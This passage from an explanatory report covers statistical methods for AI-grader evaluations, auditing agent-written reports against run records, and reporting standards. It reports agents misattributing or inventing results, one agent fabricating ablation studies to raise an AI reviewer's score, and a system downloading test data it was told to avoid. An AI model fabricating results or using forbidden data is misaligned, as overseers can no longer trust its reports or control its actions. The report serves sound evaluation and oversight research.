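Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the average without estimating recall or specificity. People label a random sample of the test items, and the evaluator measures how far the grader's average differs from theirs on that sample:

PPI estimate = grader's average on the test items − (grader's average − human average on the labelled items)

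Suppose the grader flags 7 of 250 randomly chosen transcripts, and people reviewing the same 250 find misbehaviour in 3. The grader's rate is 1.6 points too high on this sample, so the PPI estimate is the grader's overall rate of 3.0% minus 1.6 points, or 1.4%.

A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human average and adjusts it using the grader's results:

PPI++ estimate = human average + λ × (grader's average on the test items − grader's average on the labelled items)

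The software chooses the weight λ to minimise the variance. A useless grader gets a weight near zero, which leaves the human average almost unchanged. For 1,000 graded transcripts and 250 random ones with human labels, the formulas in Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give these approximate standard errors:

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
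| Rogan–Gladen | 1.4 points |
| PPI | 1.1 points |
| Human labels only | 0.7 points |
| PPI++ | 0.6 points |

These figures are rough, because a random sample of 250 would include only about three cases of misbehaviour.

Chen and colleagues found the same order among the three corrections on real data. They took Chatbot Arena votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models and used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as graders. In each of 1,000 repetitions, they treated a random 10% of the votes (40 to 50 votes) as the human labels. The average 90% interval for Claude's win rate was 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with PPI, and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen. For three of the six pairings of grader and opponent, the interval from the grader's uncorrected verdicts never contained the true win rate.

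Lee and colleagues nevertheless prefer Rogan–Gladen because it works even when the share of positives differs between the labelled items and the test. PPI requires the labelled items to be a random sample of the test items. In the first example, the labelled set had 50 cases of misbehaviour in 250 transcripts and the grader flagged 44 transcripts, so its rate was 2.4 percentage points too low. PPI would therefore wrongly raise the test estimate from 3.0% to 5.4%, and PPI++ would raise it to about 10%.

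The choice therefore depends on how the evaluator obtained the labels. PPI++ suits a random sample of the test, and Rogan–Gladen suits an older labelled set that the evaluator reuses. But Rogan–Gladen assumes that the grader's recall and specificity are the same on the new test as on the older set. If the 50 older cases were unusually blatant and the grader catches only half of the new ones, the corrected rate would be 2.1%, not 1.3%.

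### Significance tests on a grader's scores

Arawjo, whose evalstats software chooses interval methods for small tests, also simulated what happens when researchers run significance tests directly on a grader's scores. The simulated comparisons had no real difference to find, and the graders had biases such as a preference for longer answers. Tests on the raw scores often gave false positives far more than the expected 5% of the time. When he corrected nine common tests with PPI, their false positive rates stayed close to 5%, as long as the human-labelled items were a random sample.

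Raw scores could produce false positives even when the AI grader agreed closely with people. For ratings from 1 to 5, the false-positive rate was highest when agreement was between about 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers often call "almost perfect". A likely reason is that a grader with little random error can agree well with people even if it slightly but consistently favors one condition, and its scores then give a precise estimate of a difference that doesn't exist. For pass-or-fail verdicts, higher agreement reduced the risk, but one simulated grader with a kappa of 0.81 still gave false positives about 37% of the time.

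Arawjo found the same problem in real data. Six language models scored 860 essays by students learning English, on four topics, and he averaged their scores. A test on the averages found a significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), but trained human raters' scores for the same essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). A researcher with human scores for only 30 essays per topic would have calculated a kappa of 0.66, or "substantial agreement", and might have published the false result. The corrected test gave p = 0.31. When Arawjo redrew the 30 essays per topic 300 times, the corrected test found a significant difference in 5.0% of the draws.

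He recommends at least 30 human labels for each condition, and evalstats applies its 15-item minimum to the labels too. These minimums are too low for rare events. At a true rate of 1.3%, 30 random transcripts have a two in three chance of containing no misbehaviour. He also warns against adjusting the grader's prompt on the labelled items that the correction uses, because the grader would then look more accurate than it is.

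An AI grader has to be fairly good to be worth using. Arawjo measures this by the squared correlation between its scores and the human ones, and suggests aiming for at least 0.4 and not using the grader below about 0.2. The example grader on the 1,000 transcripts would have a squared correlation of 0.26. By his formula, combining its verdicts with 250 human labels would give an estimate about as precise as one from 317 human labels alone.

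### Graders that treat models differently

Suppose two agents both misbehave in 1.3% of transcripts, but the grader's specificity is 98% for one and 96% for the other, perhaps because the second agent writes in a more alarming style. The grader then flags 3.0% of the first agent's transcripts and 5.0% of the second's. If the evaluator applies the first agent's confusion matrix to both, the corrected rates are 1.3% and 3.8%, and the second agent wrongly appears to misbehave about three times as often.

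Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case where sharing a matrix made a wrong result much worse. Gemma 3 12B scored 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B on the biology questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with known answers. Mistral Large then graded the answers, and Fiedler estimated Gemma's lead in several ways:

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
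|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, one matrix for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, a matrix for each model | −0.2 points | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | 14.9 points | 5.9 to 23.7 |

PPI++ was the only method that put Gemma ahead, but its interval did not contain the true lead. The grader barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Youden's J, which is recall plus specificity minus one, is 0 for a grader that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. The grader's J was only 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The models were small and the grader was weak, so failures this severe may be rare with current systems.

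Fiedler recommends calculating J for each model and an interval for the difference before using one confusion matrix for both. A small difference doesn't prove that sharing a matrix is safe. On the mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in J included zero, but the shared correction turned a true lead of 0.3 points into a significant deficit of 8.9. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes another estimator, with a version that allows the grader's error rates to vary across the test.

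Error rates differ partly because graders share mistakes with the models they grade. Kim and colleagues found that models often choose the same wrong answer, and a grader that has made the same mistake marks that answer as correct. When they used models as graders, each one therefore tended to overstate the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) likewise found that a GPT-4 grader favoured its own provider's models in leaderboard data, and notes that collecting more comparisons in the same way wouldn't remove the bias.

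A grader's error rates can also depend on the prompt given to the model under test. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models about invented films, cities and scientists, and checked their answers for made-up facts. An automatic scorer had an F1 of 91.6% overall, but its false positive rate ranged from 2.6% (1 of 38) to 33.3% (7 of 21) across six prompts. With so few answers per prompt, a statistical test didn't rule out equal rates.

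A larger comparison, with 300 matched cases, gave stronger evidence. A prompt expressing confidence in the model's knowledge raised the rate of made-up facts, compared with a neutral prompt, by 9.3 percentage points according to the scorer and 2.3 points according to the reference labels. The difference between the two estimates was 7.0 points (95% interval 1.3 to 12.8). The reference labels came from another language model, so the study can't establish which grader was right.

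Crayton also tried Rogan–Gladen on another pair of prompts, with a separate matrix for each prompt based on 48 answers. The corrected difference was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. That interval is too wide to be useful, and labeling the 300 matched cases directly was simpler.

### Mistakes in the human labels

All these corrections assume that the human labels are right. Suppose the human labeller missed misbehaviour in two of the four transcripts counted as the grader's false positives. Fixing those two labels, out of 250, would change the specificity to 196 of 198 and the recall to 42 of 52, and the corrected rate would nearly double, from 1.3% to 2.5%.

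A second person should label at least some of the transcripts without seeing the first label or the grader's verdict. Rechecking only the cases where the grader and the human disagree would make the grader look better than it is, because nobody would find the mistakes they both made. If two careful people often disagree about what counts as misbehaviour, the definition needs work before any correction is worthwhile.

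### Why kappa can't replace the matrix

Reports often justify a grader with a single agreement statistic such as Cohen's kappa, but a reader can't correct the grader's flag rate from kappa alone. The example grader has a kappa of 0.82 on the 250 labelled transcripts. So does a grader that catches 45 of the 50 cases of misbehaviour and wrongly flags 10 of the 200 sound transcripts. If 1.3% of the agent's transcripts contain misbehaviour, the example grader would flag 3.0% of all transcripts and the other would flag 6.1%.

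Kappa also changes with the share of positives. The example grader's kappa would fall from 0.82 to 0.47 if 1.3% of transcripts contained misbehaviour, even with the same recall and specificity. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing graders by J instead, since neither recall nor specificity depends on that share. If a grader's error rates are the same for two models, the difference it reports in their misbehaviour rates is J times the true difference, so a grader with a J of 0.78 would show a 10-point gap as 7.8 points.

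But J can't replace the matrix either. The grader that caught 45 cases has a higher J than the other grader (0.85 against 0.78), but its corrected rate would also have a larger standard error (2.0 points against 1.4), because specificity matters more than recall when misbehaviour is rare.

### What the report should state

A report that relies on an AI grader should give at least:

- the grader's exact version, settings and prompt
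- the number of human-labelled items, how the evaluator sampled them and who labelled them
- the four counts of the grader's confusion matrix, separately for each model in a comparison
- the uncorrected and corrected scores, with the correction method and an interval that covers uncertainty in both the test and the labels.

In the example, the report could say: "The grader flagged 30 of 1,000 transcripts (3.0%). On 250 human-labelled transcripts, it caught 40 of 50 cases of misbehaviour from earlier tests and wrongly flagged 4 of 200 transcripts without misbehaviour. After Rogan–Gladen correction for these errors, the estimated rate of misbehaviour is 1.3% (95% interval 0% to 4.0%)."

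If the developer updates the grader, the old confusion matrix no longer applies, but the evaluator can estimate a new one by running the updated grader on the same labelled transcripts. If nobody has labelled any transcripts, the evaluator should report that the grader flagged 3.0% of the transcripts, not that the agent misbehaved in 3.0%.

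## Checking the report's numbers against the run records

People and language models sometimes make mistakes when copying results from the run record into the report, even when every calculation is right. In the eye study, Claude's figures nearly always matched its logs, but agents in other studies did much worse. The simplest checks need only the report and a calculator. Tracing each number to its source requires the stored files and a script, and having an AI auditor read the whole record takes even more resources.

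### Numbers that can't all be true

Some errors can be found without the run records because the numbers in a report must be consistent with one another. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) points to two tools from psychology that check for this. Statcheck recalculates p-values from the test statistics printed beside them. Researchers used it to check about a quarter of a million p-values and found at least one inconsistent p-value in around half of the papers. GRIM finds averages that are impossible for the stated sample size.

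The numbers in an evaluation report can be checked against each other. If one model leads another by 6.0 points with a standard error of 3.0, the p-value must be about 0.05, so a reported 0.005 is wrong. If a judge gave whole-number ratings to 20 answers, their average must be a multiple of 0.05, so 7.20 and 7.25 are possible but 7.23 isn't. A pass rate of 87% on 20 tasks is impossible for the same reason. The check on averages and pass rates gets weaker as the test grows, and with 100 or more whole-number ratings, every average with two decimal places is possible.

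For a classifier, the reader can often rebuild the whole confusion matrix. Suppose a report on Filter A gives a recall of 0.40, a precision of 0.667 and an accuracy of 97.2%, on 1,000 requests of which 50 are harmful:

1. The filter blocked 0.40 × 50 = 20 harmful requests.
2. It let the other 30 harmful requests through.
3. It blocked 20 / 0.667 = 30 requests in total, so 10 of them were harmless.
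4. It let the other 940 harmless requests through.

The accuracy must therefore be (20 + 940) / 1,000, or 96.0%. The recall alone rules out 97.2%, because 30 missed requests leave at most 970 correct decisions out of 1,000.

The mismatch doesn't show which number is wrong or why. The accuracy may be a typing error or come from another run. The writer may also have scored one run by two different rules. If 20 of Filter A's misses were timeouts, a writer who left them out of the accuracy but counted them in the recall would report 98.0% accuracy and 40% recall, figures that can't both describe the same 1,000 requests.

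Rounding limits how much the reader can recover. If the report rounded the precision to 0.7, the filter could have wrongly blocked from 7 to 10 harmless requests, and its accuracy could be from 96.0% to 96.3%.

### Searching for a matrix that fits

Some combinations of scores are hard to solve by hand. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2023) describes software that searches for any confusion matrix that fits them. The user enters the number of positives and negatives in the test set, the reported scores and their rounding. For the filter test, there could be 0 to 50 true positives and 0 to 950 true negatives, which makes 48,501 possible matrices. If none of them gives all the reported scores, the report and the assumed test set are inconsistent. To save time on larger test sets, the software takes each possible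 number of true positives and solves for the numbers of true negatives that would fit.

The method supports 20 scores, including F1, MCC and kappa. Kovács and Fazekas (2023) present free software for it, *mlscorecheck*, and give an example with 100 positives and 1,000 negatives. In that example, an accuracy of 0.8464, a recall of 0.81 and an F1 of 0.4894 are consistent. No confusion matrix fits if the accuracy is changed to 0.8474, or if 110 positives are assumed instead of 100.

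The user has to know how the report averaged its scores. Suppose a filter blocks 9 of 10 harmful requests in one language and 10 of 40 in another. Its recall is 38% over all 50 requests, but the average of the two languages' recalls is 57.5%. A report that gave 57.5% would fail a test that assumed a single confusion matrix, even though the calculation was correct. The older tool DConfusion, which recovers some features of the matrix from reported scores, ignores averaging, so it can raise false alarms in such cases. Kovács and Fazekas have separate tests for averaged scores.

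Kovács and Fazekas describe the inconsistencies their software finds as certain, which is true of the arithmetic. But the user supplies the description of the test, so an inconsistency may only mean that the description was wrong. Even that can be valuable, because it shows that the test wasn't what readers assumed. Their earlier study of more than 100 papers on finding blood vessels in retinal images traced inconsistent scores to the treatment of the images' circular field of view. The papers used the same images, but their scores weren't directly comparable, which biased the rankings in almost all of them. In research on predicting premature birth, another team had reimplemented the methods of 11 papers to expose a flaw in how they were tested. Kovács and Fazekas say their software can detect that flaw from the published scores alone.

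Passing the test proves much less than failing it, because figures can be consistent with each other and still be wrong. For example, if a writer reported Filter B's recall, precision and accuracy under Filter A's name, the three figures would still pass.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

A misattributed number is one that appears in the run record but that the report gives for the wrong experiment, metric or run. Alfaqeeh and colleagues measured how common misattributed numbers are with Into the Unknown, a benchmark in which nine AI agents each wrote follow-up papers to 15 recent papers in the physical and computational sciences. A judge model, GPT-6 Astra, first checked each submission's integrity, including whether the paper matched the code and its numbers matched the stored results. Only 21 of the 135 submissions passed this check.

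The judge rarely recorded outright cheating. Submissions failed 52% of the criteria on whether the paper matched the code and 38% of those on tracing numbers, but only 1% of those on hard-coded results. One paper reported 400 rounds of training, but the logs showed 320. Another reported ten repeats, but the agent had run nine.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues then labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors rather than results. Among the 211 results, 158 were traceable to the right source, 47 were misattributed and 6 weren't in the files at all. After adjustment for how the researchers picked the sample, about four in five of the unsupported numbers were misattributed. Here are some of them:

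| What the paper reported | Where the number came from |
|---|---|
| An error of 0.045 for the proposed method | A standard deviation from a different experiment |
| A fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The baseline method's run |
| An average over three repeats | One of the repeats |
| A cost multiplier of 1.57 | A line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds |

Even the six missing numbers weren't necessarily inventions, because an agent may have calculated a value while writing and never saved it.

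### Why finding the number isn't enough

The obvious automatic check is to search the files for each reported number. In the labelled sample, this check accepted all 158 traceable results, but it also accepted 50 of the 53 unsupported ones. Alfaqeeh and colleagues report that it accepts between 87% and 95% of unsupported numbers, depending on the sample. It can't catch a misattributed number, because that number is by definition in the files. The files also contain so many numbers that most values appear in them by chance. When the researchers altered reported values to make them certainly wrong, 88% still matched a number in the files.

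Their own checker also looks at what the matching number describes. It uses fixed rules rather than a language model, and works as follows:

1. **Collect the claims.** It extracts numbers with a decimal point, percent sign or exponent, along with the surrounding text. For a number in a table, it takes the row label, column header and caption.
2. **Match the value.** It searches the result files and logs for values that round to the reported number. It ignores the agent's prose and code, since a number typed there doesn't show that an experiment produced it.
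3. **Score the context.** It counts the words that the claim's surroundings share with the label on the stored value. It ignores matches from bulk data such as long lists of raw measurements.
4. **Try decoys.** It repeats the scoring with ten nearby values. For a reported 0.4583, these run from 0.4573 to 0.4593.

The context score is:

Score = shared words / √(distinct words in both × words around the claim)

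Suppose the text around the claim has eight distinct words and the label has five. If they share four, they contain nine distinct words in total and the score is 4 / √(9 × 8), or 0.47. If they share only one, the score is 1 / √(12 × 8), or 0.10, which is below the checker's threshold of 0.12.

The decoys guard against false matches in files that can hold a dense grid of similar results under similar labels, where almost any value would match a well-labelled entry. The checker certifies a number only if its context score is higher than every decoy's.

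In one paper, the value 0.8749 for "half-chain entropy" matched a stored 0.87487 labelled "half_chain_entropy_bits". The match scored 0.38, higher than any decoy, so the checker certified the value. Another paper gave a result of 0.1000, which appeared 24 times in the agent's files. The best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, and the checker left the number uncertified. The human labels agreed with the checker in both cases.

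### An uncertified number isn't a false one

On the 211 labelled results, the checker's confusion matrix was:

| Human label | Certified | Not certified |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable (158) | 78 | 80 |
| Misattributed or not found (53) | 7 | 46 |

The check certified 85 numbers, of which 78 were traceable, a precision of 92% (95% interval 84% to 97%). But 80 of the 126 numbers it didn't certify were also traceable. It missed many of these because a sentence containing several results shared too few words with any one label, or because a log line with a generic label scored higher than the true source.

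The sample was chosen to include more certified numbers than a random one would. Adjusted for this, the share of results that the checker certifies is only 23%. In a report with 100 results, it would certify about 23, and about 21 of those would be traceable. Between 44 and 55 of the other 77 would also be traceable, so a reader who treated every uncertified number as false would be wrong more often than right.

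Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared the checker with a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, which saw the text around each claim and the three best matches. This table covers the 129 results that they hadn't used to tune any method:

| Method | Traceable results accepted (of 94) | Unsupported results accepted (of 35) |
|---|---|---|
| Number appears anywhere | 94 | 33 |
| Checker | 51 | 6 |
| Language model | 91 | 11 |
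| Checker and language model both accept | 51 | 1 |

The checker and the language model have the same precision, 89%, but make different errors. The language model finds nearly all the traceable results but also accepts more unsupported ones. This difference was larger over all 211 results, where the language model accepted 19 unsupported ones and the checker accepted 7. Using both works well, because the language model rejected five of the six results that the checker wrongly certified in this table and none that it certified correctly. A sensible procedure is to accept the results that both accept and have a person check the rest, starting with those that both reject.

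The labels are fairly reliable, but they came from two members of the research team. The two agreed on 45 of the 48 results that both labelled. But when one of them relabelled 20 earlier results, 5 labels changed, all towards misattribution, so some results labelled "traceable" may not be traceable.

The checker would need changes before it could handle an evaluation report. It skips whole numbers, so it would miss the 20, 30, 10 and 940 in Filter A's confusion matrix. It also can't trace a figure the writer worked out while drafting, such as the difference between two scores. Saving every calculated figure under a descriptive name would make these figures traceable, and a program could then insert them into the report.

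### Reviewers who see only the paper

How often a report and its files disagree depends heavily on the agent. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), three agents wrote 39 computer science papers each, and two of the researchers compared every paper with its code, logs and results. They found mismatches in 5% of the papers by Codex (running GPT-5.4), 31% by Claude Code (Opus 4.6) and 77% by Kimi Code (K2.5).

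Zhang and colleagues classify these mismatches as "fabricated results", a category that also includes papers whose stated settings differ from the code. A number that doesn't match the results file may be misattributed rather than invented. They also found results that were clearly invented, including baselines that Kimi Code reported without running.

An automatic reviewer that saw only the papers gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as its estimated average of 5.42 for human submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. AI reviewers with access to the files scored all three agents 0.4 to 0.9 points lower, though part of that drop may come from using different reviewers rather than from the files. The paper-only reviewer also didn't distinguish well between stronger and weaker papers. It scored accepted human papers only 0.25 points above rejected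 ones, whereas human reviewers had scored them 1.52 points apart.

Reviewing a paper without its results files can encourage fabrication. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka et al., 2025) describes a system whose writing agent revises its paper in response to an AI reviewer. When the reviewer complained of too few ablation studies (experiments that remove one part of a method to measure its effect), the agent often made some up. The paper's review score then rose, because the reviewer didn't have the results files and couldn't tell that the studies were invented.

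Miyai and colleagues told the agent not to invent data and gave it clearly structured summaries of the real results. The instruction alone was not enough, and the summaries helped more. Even with both, at least two of the three papers they released described secondary experiments that were never run. For one of the three research topics, they released a version with a review score of 6 because the versions that scored 6.25 and 6.50 contained more false numbers and claims.

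If a reviewer asks for confidence intervals in an evaluation report and the AI agent writing it can't access the item-level results, the agent may make up plausible intervals. A reviewer who asks for a missing figure should also ask for the script that calculated it.

### Auditors with the files

Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, tested how much the run record helps an AI auditor. Their research system saves every step of its work in a record that separate audit agents can search. The researchers took 50 claims from the system's report on classifying variable stars and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. An auditor running GPT-5.6 Sol then had to find the false claims. Its F1 was 96.5% with the run record and 26.8% with only the report. Flagging all 50 claims would have given 66.7%, so the auditor must have missed most of the false ones without the record.

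Even with access to the records, auditors did worse on two other research systems, where the evidence was harder to find. One was a general coding agent whose working directory contained several summaries that mixed results from different versions of the model. Auditors noticed that the report had inflated the F1 scores for rare classes in only 7 of 9 audits. In the other system, the report understated how often the classifier confused two rare classes, giving 34% instead of 43%. Auditors caught this in only 5 of 9 audits because the true figure was in a notebook's output rather than in the main results table. These numbers show a classifier's error structure, and a report's writer can make them much easier to check by saving one final confusion matrix under a clear name.

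Audit agents also helped human reviewers find errors. Eight reviewers each had an hour to find errors planted in a paper. The four who had the paper and its code found an average of 0.25, and the four who also had an audit agent and the full record found an average of 3.5. With so few reviewers, the size of the benefit is uncertain, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the agent from that of the extra records. Human review also helped, as when one reviewer challenged an error the agent had reported and the agent withdrew the finding after looking at the evidence again.

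Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, since each contradicts a specific entry in the record. But the audit agents also found a real fault when one of them discovered that the research system had downloaded test data it was told to avoid. The agent identified when the download happened, and the researchers went back to an earlier checkpoint and reran the work with tighter restrictions.

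### When two judges disagree

An auditor's verdict also depends on which auditor it is. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second judge, Claude Opus 5.5, grade 30 of the Into the Unknown submissions with the official instructions and criteria:

| | Second judge passes | Second judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Official judge passes | 5 | 1 |
| Official judge fails | 7 | 17 |

The second judge passed 12 submissions and the official judge passed 6. An exact McNemar test on the eight submissions where they disagreed gives p = 0.07, so the table alone is weak evidence that the second judge is more lenient. The individual criteria provide stronger evidence, because the second judge failed an average of 5.4 percentage points fewer of them per submission (p = 0.014).

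Running the same judge again wouldn't have exposed the problem. The official judge graded every submission four times and gave the same verdict each time on 90% of the criteria, which shows only that its standard is stable. Nobody has checked the disputed criteria by hand, so it isn't clear which judge's verdicts are closer to those a careful person would give.

The official judge may also have a conflict of interest, because it is an OpenAI model and 17 of the 21 submissions that passed came from OpenAI's two agents. The second judge, an Anthropic model, was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, though the difference between companies could easily be due to chance. It still ranked OpenAI's agents first, so favouritism is an unlikely explanation for their lead. Anyone who publishes an integrity pass rate should name the judge and, if possible, include a second judge's figure.

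Judges may also check too little. The official judge rated Opus 5.5's papers almost as highly as those of GPT-5.6 Sol, but the checker certified only 14% of Opus 5.5's numbers, compared with 63% of Sol's. The judge had only two or three criteria per submission for tracing numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that it checked the headline results, which were usually right, but not the many other numbers. They treat this as a hypothesis because they haven't labelled enough of Opus 5.5's results to confirm it.

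### What the checks miss

Suppose the report on Filter A contains only one result: "The filter was 96.0% accurate on 1,000 requests." A score of 96.0% is possible with 1,000 requests, the number is in the right results file under the right name, and an auditor with the whole run record would confirm it. But the report omits that the filter missed 30 of 50 harmful requests.

All of these checks test whether a number or claim in the text is true. They can't detect when the writer reports a true number but leaves out its uncertainty interval or a related, less favorable result. An auditor may also judge the analysis, as Bertran and colleagues' auditor did, but a request to verify the report's claims gives it no reason to look for missing ones.

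In one example from Queen and colleagues' experiment, the coding agent had used the same data to choose its model and to measure the final result, and its original report included a warning about this. The researchers deleted the warning. All three auditors missed the deletion, although the evidence was still in the record, scattered over separate experiments.

The official judge on Into the Unknown had criteria for selective reporting, and submissions failed only 5% of them. That could mean that the agents rarely reported selectively or that the judge rarely detected it, and there are no human labels for omissions to show which.

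### Starting from the run record

To find what is missing, the reviewer has to work in the opposite direction, from the record to the report. The following routine is short enough for a routine evaluation:

1. **List what exists before reading the report.** Write down the number of items, the runs started and completed, the excluded items, and every metric, subgroup and comparison that the software calculated.
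2. **Reconcile the counts.** Check that the planned items, minus any missing ones and plus any repeats, equal the rows in the results file.
3. **Look up each headline's companions.** The table below lists the main ones.
4. **Calculate what nobody calculated.** If the item-level results exist, produce the interval and the confusion matrix.
5. **Compare the list with the report.** Add anything that could change a reader's decision, and state plainly what the record can't supply.

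| If the report gives | Look in the run record for |
|---|---|
| An accuracy | The four counts and the share of positives |
| Any score | The number of items, groups and repeats |
| One metric | The other metrics from the same run |
| One run | The log of every run started |
| A lead on one benchmark | The other benchmarks that both models took |
| A rate from an AI grader | Human labels for the same grader |
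| A conclusion without a caveat | Warnings in the logs and earlier drafts |

Comparing the number of responses in a report with the number its design implies can reveal missing and repeated runs that the total alone doesn't show. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) measured how far Google's Gemini models go to please their users. It combined 350 prompts, eight model variants and three sets of instructions, which should have produced 8,400 responses, but the released file has 8,830 rows. Keough explains that three of the planned combinations are missing and that 433 rows are reruns, probably of failed batches. Some combinations appear five times and so count five times in every average. Keeping one row per combination moved the average score without special instructions from 2.21 to 2.22 on a five-point scale and changed no rankings.

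Keough also found that the software didn't log which model graded each response, though it could switch to a different judge model when the main one reached its usage limit. Recalculation can't recover this information. The paper acknowledges the omission and advises anyone repeating the study to log the judge model.

A language model can do most of this work, provided it makes the list before it sees the report. If it reads the report first, it may only look for support for what the report covers. None of the studies above tested an auditor that works this way, but Queen and colleagues' method would be easy to adapt for such a test. Researchers would start with complete reports, delete an interval, a row of the confusion matrix or a caveat from each, and count how many deletions the auditor finds.

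The routine depends on a complete record. If an agent deleted a bad run along with its log entry, the list would omit that run, and the report would pass this check as well.

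## Making complete reporting a requirement

A reviewer can find a missing interval in a finished report, but preventing the omission takes less work. Whoever commissions the report can hold it to a published standard, have software generate the tables, require the release of item-level results, or instruct or train the language model to report more fully. Generated tables and released data give the most protection, because neither relies on the model to include a figure.

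### What the standards require

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A report earns half a point for meeting the minimum on each of the 28 criteria, or one point for meeting the criterion fully. For uncertainty, the minimum is a standard error or a confidence interval with its confidence level, and full credit also requires the number of runs. All of this must appear in the report itself, so an interval given only in a separate technical paper earns no credit.

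Ortin (2026), in *SafeLLM4SE*, proposes a minimum standard for testing language models on software engineering. The two standards compare as follows:

| Item | STREAM | SafeLLM4SE |
|---|---|---|
| Interval for the main score | Minimum (or a standard error) | Required |
| Number of runs | Full credit | Required |
| Spread between runs | Optional | Required |
| Rule for when to stop running | Not listed | Required if there was one |
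| Number of test items | Minimum | Not listed separately |
| Check of an AI grader against people or another grader | Minimum | Not listed |
| Confusion matrix | Not listed | Not listed |

Many of the tests these standards cover, such as coding tasks, have no classes to confuse, so it makes sense that the standards don't require a confusion matrix. But a report on Filter A could give only its accuracy, with an interval and the number of runs, and still meet both standards on uncertainty. A careful assessor might object, since STREAM requires a reason for the choice of summary statistic for full credit. Evaluators of classifiers could add the full matrix to either standard, as Madeyski and colleagues recommend for literature screening. For an AI grader, STREAM accepts an agreement statistic such as Cohen's kappa, but the four counts would be more useful there too.

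For full credit under STREAM, a report must also state which scores would count as evidence for or against a dangerous capability, and whether the evaluators chose them before the test. Claude Code's reports in the immigration experiment mostly lacked such a rule when the prompt pushed for a positive verdict, and more statistics wouldn't have filled that gap.

A report can omit the interval for the model's score and still get a high total score on STREAM. For a test with an AI grader and a human baseline, 23 of the 28 criteria apply, and such a report could meet 22 of them. Anyone who grades reports with STREAM should therefore publish the result for each criterion.

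### What the interval covers

Both standards require an interval, but neither has a field for stating what kind of variation the interval covers. One of STREAM's model answers gives a mean of 47.3% over ten runs, with a 95% interval of 42.1% to 52.5%. Another gives the standard deviation as 8.2 points. Two standard errors are then 2 × 8.2 / √10, or 5.2 points, which matches the interval, so it seems to cover only the variation between runs. With just 48 questions in the invented test, an interval that applied to other questions of the same kind could extend up to 14 points either side of the mean.

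Ortin's worked example has the same limitation, though he states it clearly in the text. He ran Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 30 times on the 164 problems of HumanEval, a programming benchmark. It solved 93.4% on average, with an interval of 92.9% to 93.8%. The published figures are enough to estimate the interval for similar problems, using Miller's formula for repeated runs:

1. The scores of the 30 runs had a standard deviation of 1.10 points. The average variance within a problem is therefore 164 × 0.0110², or 0.020.
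2. The total variance of pass-or-fail results at this score is 0.934 × 0.066, or 0.062. That leaves 0.042 for differences between problems.
3. The standard error is √((0.042 + 0.020/30) / 164), or 1.6 points, and the 95% margin is about 3.2 points.

This margin is nearly eight times the published 0.4 points. The conclusion would still hold, because Gemini led the other model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, by 11 points, but it would not have held with a lead of 2 points.

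The NeurIPS paper checklist asks authors whether they report error bars or similar information, and its guidelines tell them to state which sources of variation the error bars cover. Authors may answer "no" if they give a reason, such as the cost of repeated runs.

### Whether checklists work

McCaslin and colleagues call the reproducibility checklist that NeurIPS introduced in 2019 perhaps the most successful standard of its kind, and note that machine-learning conferences have widely adopted such standards. But authors can complete a checklist without calculating a correct interval. Arawjo puts the share of benchmark papers with any statistics at 16%, which suggests that many authors still omit them, but doesn't show how many would have omitted them without a checklist. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare similar papers from before and after a conference adopted the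 checklist item, and check whether the intervals are correct as well as count them.

There is some indirect evidence that reporting requirements improve AI-written reports. MathModelAgent's fixed template seems to have made its statistical reports more complete, and the instruction to write "Insufficient information" made the gaps in the generated model cards visible. A standard for AI-written reports should therefore require an entry in every field, even if it is "not calculated".

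Official guidance is still new. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST, the US government's standards institute, asked for comments by 31 March 2026 on a draft called AI 800-2. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft's practices as voluntary. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) wrote a companion NIST report, AI 800-3, on a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty. NIST applied it to 22 language models on three benchmarks and found that it often measures uncertainty more precisely than current methods. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published a best-practice document that does not cover how to interpret results, which is where many AI-written reports go wrong.

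### Letting code write the numbers

If software calculates the figures and puts them into the report, the language model can't omit or miscopy them. Pydantic's *Report Evaluators* describes such a tool. After all the test cases have run, the tool compares each output with the expected one and adds a confusion matrix to the report. It can also plot how precision and recall change with the threshold for flagging an item.

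The tool has no built-in confidence interval, but users can write a function that adds a table, and a Wilson interval takes only a few lines of code. Someone still has to check how that code handles edge cases. One of Pydantic's examples reports a precision of zero for a class that the system never predicted. Precision is undefined in that case, and a reader might take the zero to mean that every prediction of that class was wrong.

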